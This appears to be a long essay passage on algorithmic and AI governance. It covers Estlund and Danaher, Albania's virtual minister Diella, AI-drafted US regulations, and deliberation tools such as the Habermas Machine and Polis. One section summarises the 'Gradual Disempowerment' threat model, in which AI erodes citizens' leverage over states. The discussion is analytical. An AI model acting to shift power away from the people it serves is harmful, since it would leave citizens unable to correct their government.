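Many democrats deny that politics has right answers, or that anyone knows them better than anyone else. Estlund thinks that there probably are right answers and that some people probably do know them better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dietician may know exactly what her neighbour should eat without having the right to control his diet.

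Estlund argues that authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which is a version of public reason. No group of experts can meet this standard. Even if education improves people's judgement, the educated may share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their education does good, and a citizen can suspect this without being unreasonable. Democracy avoids this problem because it does not require agreement on who the experts are. Estlund also requires democratic procedures to produce better results than a random choice, but he compares results only among procedures that reasonable people could accept.

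The dietician example makes his argument look easier to defend than it is, because her neighbour's meals are mostly his own business, whereas no citizen has a private right to decide who gets a council flat, and someone must decide that for everybody. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgement. On that account, knowing better can do a good deal to justify authority, although Raz allowed that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

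One of Estlund's own examples helps his opponents. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger cannot escape the duty by rejecting her authority, because doing so would be wrong. An instrumentalist can say that citizens who refuse a machine's direction are like this passenger if the machine would save many lives. Estlund can answer that the passenger has no reasonable ground to doubt the attendant, while citizens do have grounds to doubt anyone who proposes to rule them. The dispute then depends on whether citizens still have those grounds when the expert is a machine.

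### An expert with no interests of its own

If an algorithm has no interests of its own, it cannot be bribed, and it belongs to no social class. Giving it power also avoids one of the insults in epistocracy, which ranks some citizens above others. People can test it on thousands of old cases before it governs anybody, which they could never do with a human candidate. These advantages answer many of the ordinary reasons for distrusting experts.

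Estlund's worry about hidden bias never depended on selfishness, so it also applies to models, which can acquire a bias from their training data without any motive. Whether a test would reveal that bias depends on the kind of decision. In the bail study, researchers could check predictions against whether released defendants returned to court. For asylum claims, the only available answers may be officials' own decisions, so a model that shared the officials' prejudice would score well. Reasonable doubt about a model is therefore much weaker where its results can be observed and everyone agrees on what counts as success.

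Even a machine with no interests of its own will serve someone's interests, because people choose its goal and its data and can replace it with a new version overnight. A citizen who objects to the machine's power is objecting to the power of those people. They might answer that an elected parliament gave the machine this task and can take it away again. That is a good answer, but it relies on the parliament's authority and would justify using a less accurate machine equally well.

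Estlund's reply thus survives as an objection to rule by machine on the strength of expertise alone. It leaves room for voters' representatives to delegate a great deal. (Danaher extends the reply to algorithms whose workings citizens cannot follow, and whether people would in fact accept a machine's decisions is a separate matter for experiments.)

### Voting on aims and delegating means

This view assumes some agreement on what "best" means. The bail model can be used to reduce missed court dates or to reduce the number of people in jail, and its accuracy is no reason to prefer either use. Somebody has to decide how many missed dates are worth one person's freedom. Citizens disagree about that, and none of them need be wrong about the facts.

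Instrumentalists have a good answer, which is to let citizens vote on aims and leave the means to whoever is best at finding them. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed such a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), with politicians and officials responsible for the means. The economist Robin Hanson has a more mechanical version that he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt policies that betting markets predicted would raise it. A sufficiently good AI system could replace the markets.

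Democracies already do something similar with central banks. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Few people think this abolishes self-government. But the target is one number that anyone can check, and the bank's governor has to explain in public why inflation has missed it. Most policies have several aims, and the difficulty is deciding how to trade them off against each other.

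If voters decide on each aim separately, the aims they choose may be impossible to achieve together. Suppose that a third of voters want lower taxes and a balanced budget, a third want lower taxes and more spending on hospitals, and the rest want more spending on hospitals and a balanced budget. Each aim has a two-thirds majority. If the government cannot achieve all three, the machine must drop an aim that most voters wanted.

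The instrumentalist can improve the design by having the machine work out several feasible packages, with the likely consequences of each, and letting citizens choose. This would help voters a great deal, but it would also bring back much of the discussion that delegation was meant to avoid. People often learn how much they care about an aim only when they see what they would have to give up for it, as Oregon's legislators did with their fixed health budget. Some citizens also object to a means in itself. They may want less benefit fraud but still refuse to let the state read everyone's bank statements to find it.

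The division between aims and means works best where the aim is simple, most people share it, and they can see whether the government has achieved it.

### Albania's AI minister

Public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state, seems to meet these conditions fairly well. Nearly everyone wants the state to pay fair prices and to buy from firms that haven't paid bribes. Albania has a long history of corruption, so the case for replacing officials who might take bribes is stronger there than in most of Europe.

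In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, but the government did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would stop people from manipulating the system. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

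Diella is not legally a minister. DW explains that Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, and that the presidential decree of 15 September 2025 approving the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". This is better for accountability than the publicity suggested, since voters and parliament have an identifiable person to blame. But it also means that Diella, which was supposed to guard public money independently, is controlled by the head of the government that spends it.

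Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. A month after the appointment, DW found that it was still giving users simple answers there, and found no evidence that it made decisions. The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervisors. The avatar appeared on screens in parliament to defend its appointment, and the sitting ended in uproar after 25 minutes. Jakes reports in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* that it has also featured at international conferences. In a later DW report, the IT expert Besmir Semanaj still saw no public evidence that the system had begun to make decisions on its own.

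AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, runs the state's digital infrastructure and, according to Tirana Times (2025), is under the prime minister's authority. The paper reported that in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, and AKSHI's director and deputy director went under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials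 and two company owners but had not indicted anyone, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

An instrumentalist can fairly point out that all the accused are human, and that officials who rig tenders are the reason to want a machine. There is also no evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. But if the allegations are true, the people in charge of the software could profit from rigged tenders in a way that software cannot. A firm that could no longer bribe the official who compares bids might try to bribe the official who maintains the program that compares them. That bribe could be worth more, since one change to the program would affect every tender.

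The government's plans were still changing in November 2026. On 10 November, Rama said in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement entirely by AI, according to Aleksi (2026), in the public broadcaster's report *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. A week later he presented a new model of centralised purchasing. He stressed that technology would support every step while people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a summary of the event by the government's Media and Information Agency. The two statements are compatible if software does all the work and a person signs the result, but whether the person is really deciding then depends largely on how closely they check the work.

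Rama was more specific in his speech at that event, saying that Diella would oversee technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and would draw on more than 40 public registers so that firms no longer had to collect certificates. He described these as future tasks, saying that Diella was "being prepared" and that the government was ready to start building the new system. The same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027. The government has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

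Including specifications matters because an official can rig a tender before any bid arrives. If the official asks for a feature that only one company's product has, even a machine that compares the bids impartially will choose that company. Writing the specification also means deciding what the state needs and how much quality is worth paying for, so even procurement involves choices about aims. A machine could help by flagging requirements that exclude most suppliers. But if it wrote the requirements, it would be making some of the choices that the instrumentalist had reserved for voters and their representatives.

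Rama defended the existing system with figures that the Media and Information Agency published. Purchases negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the previous year. In 2025, 23 per cent of contracts attracted a single bid, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania made considerable progress without an AI minister. They also show how easily a government can choose a flattering measure of "best", since a rigged tender with two or three bidders counts as competitive in both statistics.

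Diella does not yet provide evidence on whether machines decide better than officials, because it has not been shown to decide anything. Albania could produce some evidence fairly cheaply by running the software on several years of completed tenders without giving it any power, publishing its choices next to those of the officials, and inviting losing bidders and journalists to look for rigged contracts the software missed. Someone outside the government and AKSHI would have to run the trial. Without such a trial, even a convinced instrumentalist has no good reason to prefer Diella to the present officials.

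## The view that reliance on algorithms gradually shuts citizens out

Estlund could put his question, "what makes you boss?", to anyone who proposed to rule. John Danaher worries about a situation in which nobody ever makes that proposal. Officials adopt one useful system after another, each for good reasons, until neither they nor the public can follow how the state reaches its decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions could lose their legitimacy in this way without anyone having seized power. His argument is short:

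1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's scope to do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both a procedure's results and how it treats people, so the benefits of algorithms might still outweigh the drawback he identifies.

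When software selects taxpayers for audit, Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and dispute the factors it relies on. Knowing that it picks out likely evaders is not enough, but they need not follow every calculation. He does not say exactly how much they must understand between these two levels. This matters because most existing tax law would fail the test if citizens had to understand a system as well as a specialist does, while many predictive models would pass if a published list of factors were enough.

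He gives several reasons for the second premise. Companies keep code secret to protect their business, and agencies do so to stop people from gaming the system. Even the programmers of a predictive model often cannot explain a particular result. Each new program also tends to run on top of older ones by other teams, so understanding one program is not enough to understand the outcome. Legislators could remove the secrecy, but some current laws protect it. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that the US government buys AI models under procurement rules that are poorly suited to making suppliers disclose how they trained the models.

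Danaher distinguishes opacity from hiddenness, his term for the covert collection and use of people's data. Hiddenness is a privacy problem that an authority could end by asking everyone's consent for every item of data. The system could still be opaque, because people might have no idea why it refused them a benefit.

Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Warehouses traditionally kept books with books and DVDs with DVDs, so a worker could learn where things were. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software instead gives each item a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has space. This wastes less room, and the workers understand its purpose, but they cannot find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that public administration could come to resemble this warehouse. The example shows how people can become dependent on a system without anyone intending it. It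 shows less about legitimacy, because citizens have a claim to a say in the law that warehouse workers don't have in where the DVDs go.

### Why the remedies fall short

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to resist such systems politically and even to sabotage them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the devices that gather the data are everywhere, and he thinks it would do harm. An understaffed revenue agency can use software to find patterns of evasion that its auditors would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. He takes seriously Zarsky's point that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudice, although he notes that programmers can build prejudice into software too. Dismantling such systems would make some people worse off so that others could understand their government better.

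The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find another way for people to take part. Danaher considers four proposals and thinks none is enough by itself.

Human review was already part of European law when he wrote. A 1995 directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer cannot check reasoning that no human can follow. If the law allowed only systems that experts could interpret, citizens and judges would depend on those experts and would seldom feel able to contradict them, so rule by algorithm would give way to epistocracy. This second difficulty seems less serious than Danaher makes it. Courts often hear experts from both sides, who have every reason to point out each other's mistakes. (How well reviewers do in practice is a question for experiments.)

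The second proposal is to improve human minds. Danaher himself suggested in 2013 that drugs or implants might help prevent rule by experts, if everyone could have them. They might narrow the gap between citizens and specialists, but they would not let anyone follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data unless they changed people far more than any present technology can.

Others want citizens to watch the authorities. The engineer Steve Mann calls this "sousveillance", or watching from below, and argues that people who record their dealings with officials can confront them with evidence. These recordings are useful against an official who lies, but a recording of a benefits interview would not show the applicant why the software gave her a low score.

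The last proposal is to give each citizen an algorithmic assistant that explains the other algorithms. Danaher objects that companies and governments hold the large datasets, that citizens would depend on whoever designed their assistants, and that citizens might defer to the assistants. He cites chess, where people at the time played in teams with computers, and strong human players often made worse partners because they second-guessed the machine.

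This proposal looks much better now than it did in 2016. Someone who receives a forty-page decision can ask a language model which rule led to the rejection of their claim and what evidence might reverse it, without owning any dataset. The two social tenants who won their appeal with AI legal software used roughly this kind of assistant. They may well have deferred to it, but it let them bring an appeal they could not otherwise have afforded, and a court then judged their case.

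Danaher does not rule out a combination in which the law restricts governments to systems that experts can follow, and enhancement or partnership with machines brings ordinary citizens up to the experts' level. But he doubts that this will happen in time.

### A draft rule in twenty minutes

Danaher was writing mainly about systems that find patterns in data. Language models can also write the reasons for a decision, which is important where the law requires the government to give reasons.

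In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations, citing department records and interviews with six employees. In *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry says the department "announced" the plan, but the department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

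In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the department, which writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines, attended a demonstration of Gemini. According to people who were there, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. He took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One employee recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing. At a later meeting, according to notes that ProPublica saw, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough" and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

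The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the text in the preambles of these documents as "word salad". Agencies use the preamble to explain their reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, an agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to those comments or cannot show a rational connection between the evidence and its choice.

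Suppose the department proposes that companies inspect certain pipelines every seven years, and an engineer writes in to say that one kind of corrosion can eat through a pipe in five. Someone at the department has to shorten the interval or find a good reason not to. If a model writes a fluent reply and an official approves it without thinking the problem through, the preamble will look complete, but nobody with the power to change the rule will have considered whether the engineer is right. Drafting the reply is more than clerical work, because the duty to answer comments is one of the few places where the law makes a government exchange reasons with any citizen who cares to write.

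Writing can also change the writer's mind. A contributor to Notice & Comment argues that an official who has to write out the defence of a rule may find that it does not hold up, and that this is less likely if AI produces even the first draft. The contributor concedes that some scholars think agencies are already too attached to their proposals by the time comments arrive. If those scholars are right, automation would take away less than the law suggests, though the evidence is unclear.

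Only part of what happened next is public. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". In an AI policy, the Department of Transportation (2026) has since committed to overseeing higher-impact uses more closely and to publishing an inventory of uses. Lee reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that by August the department's published plans included AI agents that sort public comments and detect their sentiment.

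Such an inventory need not identify the rules that a model helped to write. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the legal scholar Bridget Dooling states that US agencies are using AI to write regulations. But the agencies do not acknowledge this in specific rulemakings, and AI text can go undetected, so people who might sue do not know which rules to challenge. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the department has carried out Zerzan's plan.

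One way to find out whether an agency used AI is to ask in a comment, since agencies have a duty to answer comments. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment in which his organisation, Governing for Impact, asked another federal agency whether it had used AI on a proposed rule, with which prompts, and how staff had checked the results. Ascher is not sure that the Act requires agencies to disclose every such use, but he thinks they probably have to give a reasoned reply to people who argue that it does.

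### How control could slip away

Danaher describes a gradual process but says little about what drives it from one stage to the next. There are at least four mechanisms, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The best-documented way this happens is that advice becomes the default, as it did with the survey that ranked homeless people in Los Angeles. The same could happen in rulemaking because managers allow little time for checking. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, by a former member of the US consumer finance regulator's regulations office, discusses a plan to use AI to revoke regulations. The plan came from DOGE, the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led. DOGE estimated that revoking one section of a regulation normally takes 36 hours of staff time and, according to a contributor to Notice & Comment, promised that AI would save 93 per cent of those hours,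 which would leave about two and a half. By DOGE's account, the housing department had already used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than a hundred every working day. If those figures are accurate, officials can hardly have considered each section carefully.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher favours using language models much as a manager uses junior staff. Ascher sensibly proposes that agencies produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review, and that they not use a model where checking its work would take as long as doing the work themselves. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court judgment, but would find it much harder to check a model's statement that the rule fits all of them.

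The second mechanism is that officials lose the ability to judge the advice. Ascher lists this as a risk, and quotes Dooling's remark that "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Private contractors who already write rules for some agencies are a precedent. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warn that relying on them could weaken an agency's capacity to make rules, though they accept that some agencies use contractors because they lack staff. Neither warning is based on a measured loss of skill. The Department of Transportation has lost skilled people, including more than 100 lawyers among a net loss of nearly 4,000 staff in about a year, but because of the administration's cuts. Those cuts make the tools more tempting and leave fewer people able to notice the tools' mistakes.

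The third is that software determines in advance what people will discuss. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy public comments for agencies, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. A language model does this faster, and may do it better. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses one to label each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral, although rulemaking does not count comments as votes. If officials saw only that label for the pipeline engineer, they would know that she opposed the rule but would never learn about the corrosion.

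Officials could also filter comments deliberately. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Government Executive, points out that DOGE staff had ChatGPT judge, in under 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. This use of ChatGPT came to light through a lawsuit. Walter says officials could as easily discard every comment that mentions race, but he gives no example of an agency doing so.

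Citizens can set the agenda where the law lets them propose a measure and force a vote on it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman argues that such votes can act as a safety valve for public anger, but only where there is informed debate and a strong civil society. Until recently, sponsors needed lawyers to write a text that would survive in court and organisations to collect signatures. Altman expects AI to do both cheaply and then to send each voter a different argument. Citizens would vote more often, but they would deliberate less because they would not have taken part in the same debate.

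Cheap AI drafting is surely a gain for people who could never have afforded a lawyer, and by Danaher's standard it increases participation. But if sponsors no longer have to win over unions, churches or neighbours to reach the ballot, their proposals will miss the criticism that came with that work. Altman's most alarming case, a mass deportation law that passes in 2029, is fictional. The real hurried votes he cites, in Hungary and Qatar, were government projects, and he does not attribute them to AI. He proposes a compulsory period for debate between the date a measure qualifies and the vote, which would help whether or not AI had written the measure.

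The last mechanism would matter most, but it is also the most speculative. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their citizens partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and the police, and people can refuse. If AI did most of this work and its owners paid most of the taxes, a government would have much less reason to keep its citizens content, even if they could still vote. Economic and political changes could then reinforce each other, as companies that needed few workers pressed for laws that suited them. This could happen without any machine seeking power. Citizens might understand every decision perfectly and still be unable to change it, a possibility that Danaher's argument does not cover.

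Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test, because their governments don't need to tax citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general tendency. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and remains one. The comparison gives some reason for worry, mostly about countries with already weak institutions, but it cannot show what would happen if a government also stopped needing officials and soldiers.

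The Transportation case does offer a small example of the resistance such a government would no longer face. The public knows about the plan because six employees talked to a journalist. A department that needed only a few people to approve Gemini's drafts would have fewer insiders to object.

### Is opacity the real problem?

A philosopher at the London School of Economics replied to *The Threat of Algocracy* in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025). The reply accepts that rule by algorithm seems illegitimate but denies that opacity alone can explain why. It argues that when opaque government is illegitimate, this is because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the rulers' obligations. A minister who conceals her reasons, for instance, fails in a duty to the people she governs. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so the standards that philosophers apply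 to human rulers have less force against it. Critics of algocracy would then need a different argument.

This is a good objection to the idea that a machine wrongs people by being hard to understand, but it is a weaker defense of the governments that use machines today. Zerzan and his colleagues have a legal duty to give reasons, whatever software they buy. If they adopt a system that leaves them unable to explain a rule, they have broken that duty themselves. Danaher's argument can still hold as a complaint against officials. It would fail only if no human were responsible for the decisions any more, and many people would object to that before they objected to the opacity.

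Critics can also say that Danaher compares algorithms with a government that never existed. Dooling points out that the public does not usually know which staff worked on a US regulation, or whether an outside interest supplied the wording. Courts presume officials have done their work properly. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a problem dating back to 1887. Governments need expert agencies to manage complex technology, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. In response, the law came to require records and reasons, and these requirements have piled up until they too make government harder to understand.

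Danaher replies that deference to experts may be a tolerable compromise but is not something to value, and that algorithms could widen the gap. Dooling adds that secrecy about who wrote a rule was perhaps acceptable when people could assume that the agency had at least written it itself. Still, the objection lowers the standard that algorithms must meet. An authority that replaces a clerk's unrecorded hunch with a published formula makes its decisions easier to understand, even if few people read the formula.

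Language models might go further and make the whole state easier to understand. A journalist could give one the thousands of comments on a rule and the agency's replies, and ask which objections the agency had ignored. Previously, only a well-funded organisation could have done that. But a model's explanation can draw only on what is on the record. If the agency chose its policy and then had another model write the justification, the journalist would get a clear account of reasons that nobody had acted on.

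Ascher recommends that officials who review a model's draft also see the prompts, since a leading prompt tends to produce the desired conclusion. If agencies also published the prompts and drafts, citizens could see whether someone had asked the model for the best inspection interval or for a defence of a seven-year interval. Citizens rarely learn as much about a rule that officials settled among themselves in conversation.

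## The view that AI should help people deliberate and leave the decision to them

Danaher fears that algorithms will leave citizens with less and less to do, but some researchers want to use the same technology to involve citizens more. They agree with deliberative democrats that people should exchange reasons before they decide, and point out that hardly anyone gets the chance. They would include far more people by using AI mediators, which summarise participants' views or propose common statements. People would still take part themselves, and they or the officials they elect would make the decision.

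### Why good deliberation stays small

Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland note in *Position* (2026). In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue in small groups and then answers a survey. These polls rarely include more than a few hundred people, because organisers must pay for facilitators, rooms and participants' time. Anyone can comment on a proposed US regulation, but few people read one another's comments. Town halls favour people who are confident speaking in public and free in the evenings.

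Democracies struggle to achieve wide participation, political equality and careful deliberation all at once. James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, calls this a trilemma, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). An election includes nearly everyone and counts their votes equally, but many people vote without having thought much about the issues. An online forum can combine participation with argument, but the best-organised groups tend to dominate it. A deliberative poll treats its members equally and gives them time to think, but leaves everyone else out. The United States consulted widely and carefully on how to allocate donated kidneys, and doctors and patient groups praised the resulting formula, but the process took 20 years.

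Enríquez and colleagues think AI can ease this trade-off because much of the cost of a large discussion comes from staff reading, sorting, translating and moderating comments. A language model could prompt participants to explain why they hold an opinion before they post it, group thousands of comments by theme and flag abuse. Each extra participant would then require a little computing instead of staff time.

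Enríquez and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that help people deliberate. AI should preserve people's agency by informing their choices without steering them. It should encourage mutual respect, for example by suggesting a less insulting way to make the same point. It should promote equality, so that people with poor command of the language still get a hearing and one group can't crowd out others by posting heavily. And it should support active citizenship instead of replacing it. Under this last principle, AI may spare citizens the work of finding information but not the work of understanding an opponent, because that is how people come to change their minds. For the same reason, Enríquez and colleagues don't want developers to judge these systems by user satisfaction, since people often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

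### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
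3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats these predicted rankings as ballots, counts them by a rule called the Schulze method and shows the leading candidates to the group.
5. The five people rank these statements themselves, and the same rule determines the winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the group also ranks.
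7. Each person says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never speak to one another. Professional mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side in private before proposing a settlement.

In the fourth step, the system simulates an election using the second model's predictions of people's opinions. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. People then vote, but only on the few statements the simulated election selected. If the second model predicts someone's opinion incorrectly, a statement that person would have liked may never reach the group.

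### Choosing among five rankings

The Schulze method compares the candidate statements two at a time. Suppose two of the five people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |

B beats each rival and wins, although only one of the five people ranks it first. A count of first choices would have put B last, behind a tie between A and C. B's win suits a mediator who is looking for a compromise, but it does not mean that the group agrees, because four of the five people preferred another statement.

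Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. Under the Schulze method, a chain of victories is as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks ahead of C. A also ranks ahead of B, so A wins.

The method also prevents near-identical candidate statements from splitting their supporters' votes and letting a less popular statement win. This matters because the software can produce near-copies of the same text.

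### What the experiments found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The AI mediator ran on Chinchilla, a language model already dated by then. As a measure of what AI can do, the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still useful evidence of how people respond to this kind of mediation.

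To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds rather than minutes to write a statement, and no person could read a thousand opinions between rounds.

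The researchers also measured agreement within each group as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. A group split four to one has a gap of 60 points, and a unanimous one has a gap of 100. After deliberation through the machine, the average gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When 372 other people only read and rated one another's opinions, the gap did not change. But groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be this style of mediation more than the AI.

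Finally, in 2023 the researchers ran an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Over three one-hour sessions, agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine did not check facts, so people may have converged without becoming better informed.

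Researchers have since tested related tools. De and colleagues (2025) found early evidence that a similar system can improve Community Notes, the fact-checks that users of the social network X write together. Behrendt and colleagues (2025) added AI features to the participation platform adhocracy+ and found that people took part more when it recommended comments to them. Neither result shows how a group would behave if its statement were about to become law. Tessler and colleagues (2026) leave open whether people would then take part in good faith, since someone who understood the system might exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement towards it.

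### Polis and the future of Bowling Green

Polis is an open-source platform for finding agreement among participants. They post short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass. Participants cannot reply to one another, which prevents quarrels but also keeps them from answering each other's points.

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) describes the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because nobody can vote on everything, so the software has to choose which statements each person sees next. It then places people who vote alike near each other on a map and divides the map into groups, without having to interpret the statements.

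To find statements with support across these groups, Polis multiplies the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction where there are few votes. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 80 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 74 per cent support overall but scores 0.16. A statement with 60 per cent support in each group scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it.

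In February 2025, Warren County in Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used Polis to ask what people wanted there over the next 25 years. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer. *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the results, records 1,034,868 votes from 7,890 residents. They submitted 3,940 different ideas, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*

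About one in twenty of the county's residents took part, which is remarkable for a planning exercise. The average participant cast around 130 votes, covering about 3 per cent of the ideas, so the choice of which ideas to show people mattered a great deal. Participants had also chosen to take part, so they may not have been representative of the county. A national successor called We the People instead recruited a representative sample of around 2,500 Americans, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*. That solved the problem of self-selection by giving up mass participation, as Fishkin's trilemma would predict.

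After voting closed, Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and reported how much agreement each received. The tool was made by Google's Jigsaw unit and runs on Google's Gemini model. In Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project on the ground for the non-profit behind Polis, describes reading thousands of such statements by hand as "really painful, laborious" work. Google Cloud, which sells the model, says in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that the tool saved 28 days of work.

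The county treated the result as advice. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), eight volunteer groups reviewed the public's ideas and combined them with their own, and the firm InnoEngine then synthesised the groups' reports. The county's governing body received nine priority initiatives on 30 April 2026. One includes developing the riverfront, an idea that Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, had already singled out for its approval rating of over 80 per cent, as Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* reports. Other priorities are vaguer, and it would be hard for a voter to hold anyone to the first, which is to tell the area's story with "oneness".

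The volunteer groups influenced the start of the process as well as the end, since some of the statements on the website came from a pilot with them. None of this was improper, and people rather than software made the choices. But the residents, who cast a million votes between them, did not decide which of their ideas became priorities, and nobody had to explain why an idea that scored high on Polis had been left out.

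### How governments use these tools

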